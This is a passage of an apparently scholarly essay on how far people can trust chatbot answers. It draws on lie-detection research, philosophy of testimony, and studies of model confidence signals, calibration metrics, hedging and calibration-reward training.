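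Her own example is a reliable informant who one day claims to have seen flying saucers. The listener wonders whether the informant has gone crazy, has fallen for an elaborate trick, is joking or really saw them. The informant's good record doesn't settle this, so the listener has to work out which possibility would best explain the claim.

This method is only as reliable as the folk psychology behind it. Psychologists have repeatedly tested one part of that folk psychology, the belief that people can tell when someone is lying.

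### How well people detect lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants watch or listen to speakers, about half of whom are lying, and judge each one honest or dishonest. Guessing would be right half the time. According to the Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo covered over 200 such studies and more than 24,000 observers, who were right about 54% of the time. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, cites this figure along with averages of 57% and 56.6% from two other reviews.

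The average doesn't show people's strong tendency to believe what they are told, which researchers call the truth bias. In figures that Michaelian takes from Levine and colleagues, participants judged 77.9% of honest statements and 65.1% of lies to be honest. That gives a d-prime of about 0.38, almost the same as for the students in the entrance exam study who saw a summary of the model's reasoning.

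Knowing the speaker doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust* (Michaelian, 2012) cites several studies that found no real difference between people's accuracy with strangers and their accuracy with spouses or relatives. One suggested reason is that a liar who knows the listener can tailor the lie to them.

Liars tend to speak in a higher voice, give fewer details and move their hands and fingers less. But the differences are small and vary from speaker to speaker, and the same signs can appear in honest people. Listeners mostly look for other signs. A study covering 75 countries found that by far the most common belief about liars is that they look away, which has no relation to lying. People also expect liars to move their hands more, not less. Michaelian reports that the psychologist Aldert Vrij compared common beliefs about 24 supposed cues with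 the research on each. The beliefs were right about six cues, only three of which were real signs of lying. People also believed in eleven signs that had nothing to do with lying.

In *Deception detection research*, Graham concludes that research has refuted the folk theory that liars give themselves away through visible signs. Several prominent philosophers had relied on that theory to work out when listeners may believe what they hear.

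### The case against monitoring

Michaelian uses these findings to argue that a listener who monitors speakers for dishonesty does about as well as one who trusts them blindly. A listener who judges a speaker dishonest forms no belief, so the reliability of their beliefs depends on what share of the statements they accept are honest. The table applies the rates from Levine and colleagues to 1,000 statements, using Michaelian's simplifying assumption that a blindly trusting listener accepts everything.

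| Honest statements in 1,000 | Listener | Honest statements accepted | Lies accepted | Honest share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Trusts blindly | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | Monitors | 390 | 326 | 54.5% |
| 900 | Trusts blindly | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 900 | Monitors | 701 | 65 | 91.5% |

When 90% of statements are honest, monitoring raises the honest share of the statements a listener accepts by only 1.5 percentage points, and the listener rejects 199 honest statements along with 35 lies. Whether accepted statements are honest depends far more on how often people tell the truth than on monitoring.

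People probably tell the truth most of the time. In a study by DePaulo and colleagues, participants reported telling one or two lies a day on average, and later research suggests that a few people tell many of the lies. In his 2012 paper, Michaelian attributes people's general honesty to the drawbacks of lying. A liar has to keep a story consistent while suppressing the truth, usually breaks a rule they accept, and risks punishment if the lie is discovered. These drawbacks discourage speakers from lying, so listeners benefit even if they can't tell from a speaker's face whether they are lying.

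Fricker requires that a listener would have noticed if something had been wrong, which is more than having mostly true beliefs. Michaelian describes this requirement using the philosophical term "sensitivity". A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. He agrees with Fricker that blind trust does not produce sensitive beliefs, but argues that monitoring usually doesn't either. A listener can therefore have mostly true beliefs about what people tell them and still be unable to notice the false ones.

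When people catch liars, they usually do so later and through evidence other than the liar's behaviour. Park and colleagues collected people's accounts of lies they had discovered. Information from a third party played a part in about 52% of cases and physical evidence in almost 31%. The speaker's behaviour played a part in about 11%, and was enough by itself in only about 2%. Fewer than 15% of the lies were discovered as they were told. Because the study could count only lies that people eventually discovered, it overrepresents lies that leave evidence.

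Michaelian drew on these results in 2010 to suggest that a belief can become sensitive with time, because after a while the listener would probably have heard if the speaker had lied. He was less hopeful in 2012, because many lies leave no evidence, and people who learn that a source was dishonest sometimes go on believing what it told them because they forget where the belief came from. The patient with the sore knee might hear the truth from a pharmacist a month later without connecting it with the chatbot.

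Shieber (2012), in *Against Credibility*, also uses evidence about how speakers and listeners actually interact. He uses it to reject the view that listeners must monitor a speaker's credibility to accept testimony properly. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, turns the point into a dilemma. If all that matters is having reliable beliefs, monitoring is redundant, and anyone who still requires it has to find some other value in it.

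Fricker asks listeners to judge both sincerity and competence. Lie-detection experiments show that people are bad at spotting insincerity, but they don't test how well people spot mistakes, which is what chatbot users mostly need to do. Michaelian grants for the sake of argument that people judge competence well, though he adds in a note that this assumption needs the same scrutiny. Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, claims that more than fifty years of social psychology show that people are bad at detecting both competence and deception. He suggests that people pay more attention to a speaker's social status than to whether the speaker is telling the truth. If he is right, a chatbot that writes like a well-educated professional may gain credibility from its style.

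### Two replies

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker responds to Shieber by arguing that a laboratory result shows how well people do in that laboratory, not necessarily elsewhere. She imagines researchers who lead people through an exhibit of holograms, trick mirrors and painted illusions, record their many mistakes, and conclude that eyesight is unreliable. The result would be correct for the exhibit but misleading about everyday life.

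She tells a similar story about lying. Ella, a teenager, can tell when her friends are lying because they rarely lie and look guilty and embarrassed when they do. Then her family moves, and many pupils at her new school lie often and well. Ella is as perceptive as before, but she can no longer tell who is lying. In Fricker's terms, Ella used to have an effective filter, which would have blocked every false statement she might easily have met, and she lost it when she moved.

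The logic is sound, but the story is invented, and the findings about spouses suggest that few people read even those closest to them as well as Ella reads her friends. Fricker's better argument is that people may also screen speakers using background knowledge of society, such as who has a reason to lie and who would be likely to know. Experiments on faces and voices barely test this. In Park and colleagues' study, prior knowledge exposed only about 2% of the lies that people reported, but that figure leaves out lies they never heard because they knew not to ask. Fricker claims only that the experiments don't show that people screen badly, and she leaves open how well they do it in everyday life.

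Chatbot users are in much the same position as Ella after the move. They learned to judge people in places where they knew roughly who knew what and who could be trusted. They may be just as perceptive with a chatbot, but the cues they learned to read may no longer occur alongside mistakes.

Mercier (2017) argues that people check messages against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and critically evaluate arguments. None of this depends on reading a speaker's manner, so someone who can't tell a liar's face from an honest one may still reject a story that makes no sense. Mercier's argument seems the better defence of ordinary listeners, because experiments that ask people to judge a stranger's behaviour give them little opportunity to use these abilities.

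Michaelian doubts that listeners deserve so much of the credit. His paper *The evolution of testimony* responds to Sperber and colleagues, who hold that people evolved "epistemic vigilance" because speakers often gain by deceiving. In experiments, for example, children prefer informants they know to be well-meaning. Michaelian thinks this shows that people use what they already know about a speaker, but not whether they could detect dishonesty without such knowledge. Mercier's claim could still be true despite this objection, since using what one already knows is a large part of what he means by vigilance.

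The vigilance Mercier describes helps much less when the listener knows little about either the subject or the source. The patient would balk at a chatbot that recommended fifty tablets a day, but not necessarily at one that recommended twice the safe dose, because checking plausibility requires some idea of what is plausible. Evaluating arguments has a similar limit. In the entrance exam study, a one-sided argument made students more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Vigilance therefore protects users best from outlandish mistakes, and a good chatbot's remaining mistakes may well be plausible. Mercier considers whether abilities that evolved long ago might fail against newer challenges, such as clever marketing.

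### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

Fricker's method assumes a speaker with beliefs and reasons for sharing them, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has either. Most philosophers who write about testimony say that it requires a speaker who intends to communicate something. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) thinks that present AI systems probably lack such intentions. He treats this as a presumption, and notes that some philosophers are more willing to think that even current systems have mental states.

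If the presumption is right, a chatbot can be neither sincere nor insincere, because it has no beliefs for its words to match or contradict. This is no reason to trust it more, because a chatbot that cannot lie can still produce false sentences, and it may produce them in the same way it produces true ones.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects treating a chatbot either as a person or as an instrument, like a fuel gauge. He reviews several theories of what people learn from instruments. Ernest Sosa holds that a user builds up support for an instrument's reliability by using it. Alan Millar holds that a driver knows how much fuel is left because the fuel causes the gauge's reading and the driver can recognise what the reading indicates. Freiman objects that such theories deal with the device and the user's senses but leave out the content of the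 message. For a phone charger's green light, they cover whether the light works and whether the owner sees it properly. A chatbot's output consists of statements, and Freiman wants a theory that covers those.

He also rejects testimony as a category, because theories of testimony assume a human speaker with a moral character. He proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, to acknowledge that the source is not human and keep attention on what it has stated.

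His objection to the instrument view seems too strong, because a person can mark a chatbot's statements right or wrong and treat it as a device that outputs sentences with a certain accuracy. The more serious difficulty is that a chatbot answers questions on subjects as different as grammar, tax and heart medicine. A thousand correct readings from a fuel gauge are good evidence about the next one because the gauge measures a single quantity, but a thousand correct answers about grammar are weak evidence that a chatbot is right about heart medicine. A user who treats it as an instrument still has to decide which of its past answers are relevant to the present question.

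Bell doubts that new categories help with such decisions. He includes Freiman among philosophers who revise the concepts of their field to fit AI, and notes that Freiman later coined another term, "AI-testimony". Bell would keep the concept of testimony as it is and model AI systems as testifiers, reasoning about them as if they were human speakers while accepting that they are not. He bases this on Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. Physicists have learned a great deal about gases by modelling the molecules as billiard balls, but they use only shared features, such as motion and collision, and ignore the balls' colour.

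This approach adapts questions about human advisers to AI. Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts, becomes a user choosing between two chatbots. A conclusion about people applies to chatbots only if it depends on features that both share. This approach is more useful to the patient than Freiman's category because it replaces the question of what chatbots are with several smaller questions about how they resemble people. But each supposed resemblance needs evidence, and users may assume one exists because chatbots are easy to talk to.

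### Manner, motive and understanding

Manner is a poor basis for judging a chatbot, because the few real signs of lying in people seem to come from the strain of telling the lie, and a chatbot need not undergo anything comparable when it produces a false statement. Michaelian (2012) distinguishes three bases for judging a piece of information: what one knows about the source in general, how the source produced this item, and the item itself. Chatbot users can see very little of how a reply was produced. A pause before answering may be a sign of doubt in a person, but a chatbot may pause because many people are using it. Users are left with what they know about the system and the text of the reply, including any doubt it expresses.

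People can judge a chatbot's advice by motive only in part. Even if the chatbot has no motives, as Bell presumes, the company that runs it does. A retailer can set up a chatbot to recommend the retailer's own products, and a customer who knows this can discount the recommendation, just as they would discount someone's praise for their brother's restaurant. But considering motives doesn't reveal errors that serve nobody's interest, which may include a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a painkiller.

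Users may also trust a chatbot because they attribute mental states to it, and the effect should depend on which states. A user might credit it with an ability, such as understanding pharmacology, which would be a good reason to rely on it if it had that ability. A user might also believe that it cares about them. In a person, goodwill is some evidence of good advice, because a friend who cares will look something up or admit to not knowing. But developers can train a chatbot to sound warm, and the warmth is no evidence that it has checked anything.

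Fricker's flying saucers show how a good method can fail when it relies on the wrong theory of the speaker. Suppose a chatbot with a good record states that regulators withdrew a common painkiller last month, and gives the date and a reference number. If a person said this, the listener would consider whether she was lying, joking, deceived or right. People seldom invent a reference number for no reason, so a listener who found no motive for a lie and no sign of a joke would be inclined to believe her. A chatbot, however, may produce the date and number only because they fit the kind of text it is writing. Someone who considers only the human explanations may therefore accept a false statement even after thinking carefully.

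The patient could add the missing explanation to the list. That would give the patient reason to doubt the chatbot's surprising claims, but it would help less with ordinary ones, because a made-up answer and a well-founded one may read the same.

### From hard questions to easy ones

People also judge what someone can do from what they have already seen that person do. If a stranger explains how an antifungal drug raises the level of a blood thinner, a listener will assume that she also knows which common cold remedies contain paracetamol. This inference is usually safe with people, because they tend to learn simple things before difficult ones.

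A language model need not acquire its abilities in that order. Freiman describes such a model as using patterns in large amounts of text to calculate which words are likely to occur together. A model may easily answer a question that people find hard if many reference works answer it in similar words. It may have trouble with a question that is easy for people but depends on details specific to the conversation, such as whether two products the user mentioned ten messages ago contain the same painkiller.

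The invented figures below show how much this can matter. The hard question is about the antifungal drug and the easy one is about the two products. In each group, 30 answer the hard question correctly and 78 answer the easy one correctly, so people and chatbots do equally well on each question taken separately.

| Out of 100 advisers | Both right | Only the hard one right | Only the easy one right | Both wrong |
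|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 1 | 49 | 21 |
| Chatbots | 24 | 6 | 54 | 16 |

Of the 30 people who get the hard question right, 29 also get the easy one right. A listener who hears a person answer the hard question correctly should therefore become more confident that the person will get the easy one right, going from 78% to 97%. Of the 30 chatbots that get the hard question right, 24 also get the easy one right, so the listener's confidence should rise only from 78% to 80%. After a correct answer to the hard question, a user who judged a chatbot as if it were a person would expect it to get the easy one wrong about 3 times in 100, but it would do so 20 times in 100.

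Judging a chatbot as one would judge a person can also lead users to trust it too little. Of the 22 people who get the easy question wrong, only one gets the hard question right, so a person's silly mistake is a good reason to stop asking them about drug interactions. But six of the 22 chatbots that get the easy question wrong get the hard one right, and that 27% is only slightly below the 30% for chatbots in general. A user who gives up on a chatbot because it miscounted the tablets in a packet may be giving up a source that is about as good as other chatbots on the questions the user finds hardest.

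Real systems may follow the human order of difficulty more or less closely than the one in this example, and how closely probably varies with the subject. If a system answered 99% of both kinds of question correctly, relying on the human pattern could mislead users only slightly. Where a system does make mistakes, the example gives users a reason to test it on the task at hand. The patient who wants to know whether the chatbot has kept track of their medicines would learn more by asking it to list them than by asking how the liver breaks them down.

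## Confidence signals

A pharmacist who hesitates before answering gives the patient a reason to ask someone else. Chatbots can also express doubt, by writing "I'm not certain, but" or by giving a probability, such as 70%, that an answer is correct. Researchers can often extract a measure of a model's confidence and compare it with what the model writes and what readers conclude.

### Sources of a confidence signal

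A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers treat the chosen letter's share of the probability given to the letters A to D as the model's confidence. This works less well for open questions, because a model can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the probability among them. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability of "true".

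People can also put the same question to the model several times. A model that names the same drug every time is more likely to be right than one that names five different drugs. Semantic entropy, a measure built on this idea, groups the answers by meaning, so two wordings of the same answer count as agreement.

The remaining signals appear in the reply itself. A model can state a percentage, usually because someone asked for one, or hedge in words. Patients at home normally see only these signals, not the token probabilities.

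### Two ways to score a signal

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

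An ECE of zero means that the stated confidence can be taken at face value.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures discrimination. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as a user changes how much confidence they require before accepting an answer. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Under the bell-curve assumption behind d-prime, the user with a d-prime of 1.53 in the earlier example would score about 0.86.

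A confidence signal can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for choosing among answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The table compares that signal with two invented ones for the same 100 answers, 60 of them right.

| Signal | First 50 answers | Other 50 answers | ECE | AUROC |
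|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% confidence, 45 right | 60% confidence, 15 right | 0 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 90% confidence, 45 right | 30% confidence, 15 right | 0 | 0.81 |
| Informative but inflated | 95% confidence, 45 right | 85% confidence, 15 right | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The inflated signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the well-calibrated signal above it. But users have to learn from experience that an answer marked "85%" is probably wrong, and those who take the number at face value will accept many wrong answers. Recalibration can fix this by relabelling 85% as 30%. It can't make the constant signal separate right answers from wrong ones, because that signal gives every answer the same confidence.

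### How well the signals separate right from wrong

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC figures and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Their review dates from May 2026, but the models they name, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, are much older. The table below adds results from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). Damani and colleagues used a small Qwen model that had been through reasoning training, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for each correct final answer.

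| Signal | Model and questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen letter | GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 |
| Probability of "true" | GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | Average over 30 pairings of model and task | 0.79 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 0.72 |
| Stated percentage | Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 0.50 |
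| Average probability of the answer's tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.52 |
| Stated percentage | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.47 |

Most of these rows can't be compared because the models and questions differ, but the Qwen rows can be compared within each subject. On factual questions, Qwen's token probabilities helped indicate whether an answer was right, but the percentage it stated did not. Neither helped on maths. A stated percentage looks more exact than "I'm fairly sure", but it may be no better a guide to whether the answer is right.

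Using a confidence signal with an AUROC in the usual range to filter out wrong answers can mean withholding many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. The 5% appears to be a share of all questions asked, in which case 100 questions would yield about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and roughly one in eight of the answers given would still be wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

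Newer models make fewer mistakes because they know more, but they aren't necessarily better at recognizing which of their answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from knowing more. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions published in 2025, most leading models seldom declined to answer and made many errors, while the more accurate ones achieved their accuracy by declining more often. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information needed to fully distinguish their correct answers from their errors. This goes further than the evidence, some of which they cite. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, though other work found that longer reasoning makes models less willing to decline. The figures for GPT-4 can't establish how the flagship models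 of late 2026 behave.

### What gets lost on the way to the user

Damani and colleagues say their token probabilities were poorly calibrated because a reasoning model typically settles on an answer while it is still reasoning. If the reasoning has just arrived at "42", the model is almost certain to write "42" as its final answer. The probability of that answer then mostly reflects whether it follows from the reasoning, and is little help if the reasoning went wrong.

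Information is also lost when a model with informative probabilities writes explanations that don't reflect them. Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why this happens. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They compare this with people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it. Their experiments didn't test either hypothesis.

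Telling a model to sound doubtful doesn't necessarily fix this. GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about two carts that had collided and stuck together, saying that they now had the same velocity. Steyvers and colleagues then instructed it to say it was not sure of that answer. In one version, the model made up a reason for doubt, that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision, and ended by endorsing a different answer.

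Yona and colleagues propose a stricter goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, where the wording of each answer matches the model's own uncertainty about it. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. They think this is achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state. It would be useful to the patient, but a confident answer could still be wrong. A model that learned the same wrong dose from many web pages would repeat it every time, so "I am confident" would accurately describe its internal state. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, and expect only better knowledge to reduce them.

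### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance scores none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however the grading varies from question to question, as long as every grader awards only one or zero and gives zero to abstentions. This is because some answer has at least a small chance of scoring.

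*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. On these tests, "probably B" scores the same as "definitely B", so a developer who selects models by their scores has no reason to prefer one that expresses uncertainty when it should. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that some tests use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

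The usual reward in reasoning training follows the same rule, which probably matters more because the reward shapes the model directly. Damani and colleagues point out that this reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same score as a mistake.

Changing how answers are scored changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. As a partial step, some evaluations already report accuracy on the questions a model attempted alongside its accuracy on all questions, which makes reckless guessing visible. But a model that has learned when to say "I don't know" gives users only a yes-or-no signal, and they would often be better served by an answer with an honest indication of how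 doubtful it is.

### How people read the words

People respond strongly to expressions of confidence. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Rates also differed between some near-synonyms, with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". But every rate listed is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

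Whether this responsiveness helps depends on what the phrases convey. Steyvers and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on this, with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups of questions were multiple choice, from a broad academic test called MMLU, with answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. The third group was trivia, answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which made them harder than average. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

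In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 other participants read responses that varied in two ways. The researchers worded the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and they made the explanation long or short or left it out, so that only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" remained. They assigned these versions without regard to the model's actual confidence.

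They then worked out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the judgements in which participants had read "not sure" when internal confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%. The table gives the results for the models' internal confidence and for people's estimates.

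| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default wording, people did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their scores correspond to a d-prime of between 0.3 and 0.4, about the same as people achieve when spotting lies. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. GPT-4o mini had the largest discrimination gap of the three models but only a small calibration gap, so measuring only calibration would have missed most of the problem. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject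 were no better at judging answers in it.

Matched wording recovered between a third and two-thirds of the gap in discrimination, so people evidently can use a hedge when it reflects the model's confidence. The gain may be overstated, because the researchers picked the confidence cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than with the default wording. In another experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

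Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A paragraph about how the liver breaks down painkillers may therefore make the patient more confident in the answer without containing anything that shows whether that answer is right.

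Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants tell somewhat better which of its answers were likely to be wrong. But it did not improve accuracy in the multiple-choice groups, where participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%.

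### When a hedge prompts checking

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and selected them so that exactly half were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

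| Group | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. First-person hedges still raised participants' accuracy by almost nine percentage points. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2% and of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0%. These rates give a d-prime (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one. It was 0.76 in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing some hedges seems to have made people better at judging all the answers, including the unhedged ones.

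The most likely reason is that they checked more. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, and some wrote that they had turned to Google because the system expressed doubt. Biswas and Lin found a small tendency in the same direction in ordinary chatbot conversations. If this explanation is right, a hedge can prompt people to look something up even when it carries no information about the answer's accuracy. Checking takes time, though, and it was bound to help here because the system was wrong half the time. It would help less with a more accurate system.

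Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that hedging itself has an effect. Only the first-person group differed reliably from the group without hedges, and the two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other in agreement or accuracy. People did want to use the system again less with first-person hedges (2.91 on a five-point scale) than with impersonal ones (3.36), so a company that looked only at that rating would drop the hedges that seem to have helped most.

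Most participants who saw hedges interpreted them as the designers intended. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of these 186 participants said that it could not find or understand an answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Someone who believes either of these has little reason to treat a hedge as information about the particular answer.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people classified sentiment and answered questions better when they saw the system's confidence as a number. Kim and colleagues also note that even experts often misread uncertainty expressed in numbers, and that people tend to prefer words.

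### Metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well someone's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones. AUROC is one way to measure it. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that measuring it will probably be critical in helping people decide when to take an AI system's advice, because people often trust a system more when it reports high confidence, even if its information is inaccurate.

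*The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives conditions under which a less accurate adviser with better sensitivity leads to more accurate decisions. In an invented example, one chatbot is right on 80% of 1,000 questions and sounds equally sure every time. Another is right on 76%, but it marks half of its answers "sure", of which 95% are right, and half "unsure", of which 57% are right. The user alone is right 70% of the time.

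With the first chatbot, the user does best by accepting every answer, and gets 800 right. With the second, the user accepts the 500 "sure" answers, 475 of which are right, and answers the other 500 questions alone, getting 350 right, for a total of 825. If the user's accuracy on the "unsure" questions fell below 65%, the first chatbot would be the better choice. The patient, who has no view of their own about drug interactions, would gain from the second chatbot only by taking its "unsure" answers to a pharmacist.

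Ranking systems by accuracy alone, as public leaderboards often do, would put these two in the wrong order for many users.

### Training models to report confidence honestly

Damani and colleagues changed the reward in reasoning training so that honest confidence would pay. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

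R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty that forecasters have long used, which grows as the stated confidence moves away from what happened.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 100% scores 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, an average of 0.2. A stated confidence of 60% scores 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36, which is the highest possible for that answer. In general, when the stated confidence equals the true chance p of being right, the average score is p². Since p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right also gives the model its highest average score.

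Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately absurd answers with zero confidence. With it, those answers earn zero, while an answer with some chance p of being right earns p² on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. Some other penalties would not prevent this kind of cheating. Under the logarithmic score, another standard choice, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by giving an absurd answer and earning zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to suitable penalties with a limited range, which the logarithmic score lacks.

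The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of these paragraphs from many questions, so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, maths and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
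|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model had practised. Discrimination also improved, but less, to an AUROC of 0.69. That is at the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found, and slightly below the 0.72 that the correctness-only model's token probabilities achieved on the same questions, despite being very poorly calibrated. RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to put into words roughly what its token probabilities already contained, which is still valuable to a user who sees only the words.

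Prompting alone achieved much less. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked about as well as RLCR on familiar questions but worse on unfamiliar ones, where its AUROC was 0.58 or 0.60 and RLCR's was 0.68.

Even so, a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions means the stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model was asked the same question repeatedly, it also sometimes gave incompatible answers and stated high confidence in more than one of them. A patient who asks once would see only one of those answers and no sign of the conflict.

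Other methods vary the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards the model for saying "I don't know" and finds that a moderate reward considerably reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

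Damani and colleagues score the model's answers and percentages but do not test whether people make better decisions with them. Steyvers's experiments suggest some benefit, since participants were better at judging answers when the wording tracked the model's confidence. The experiments also suggest that people would benefit mainly when they can act on their doubts by looking something up or asking someone who knows.

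## Track records

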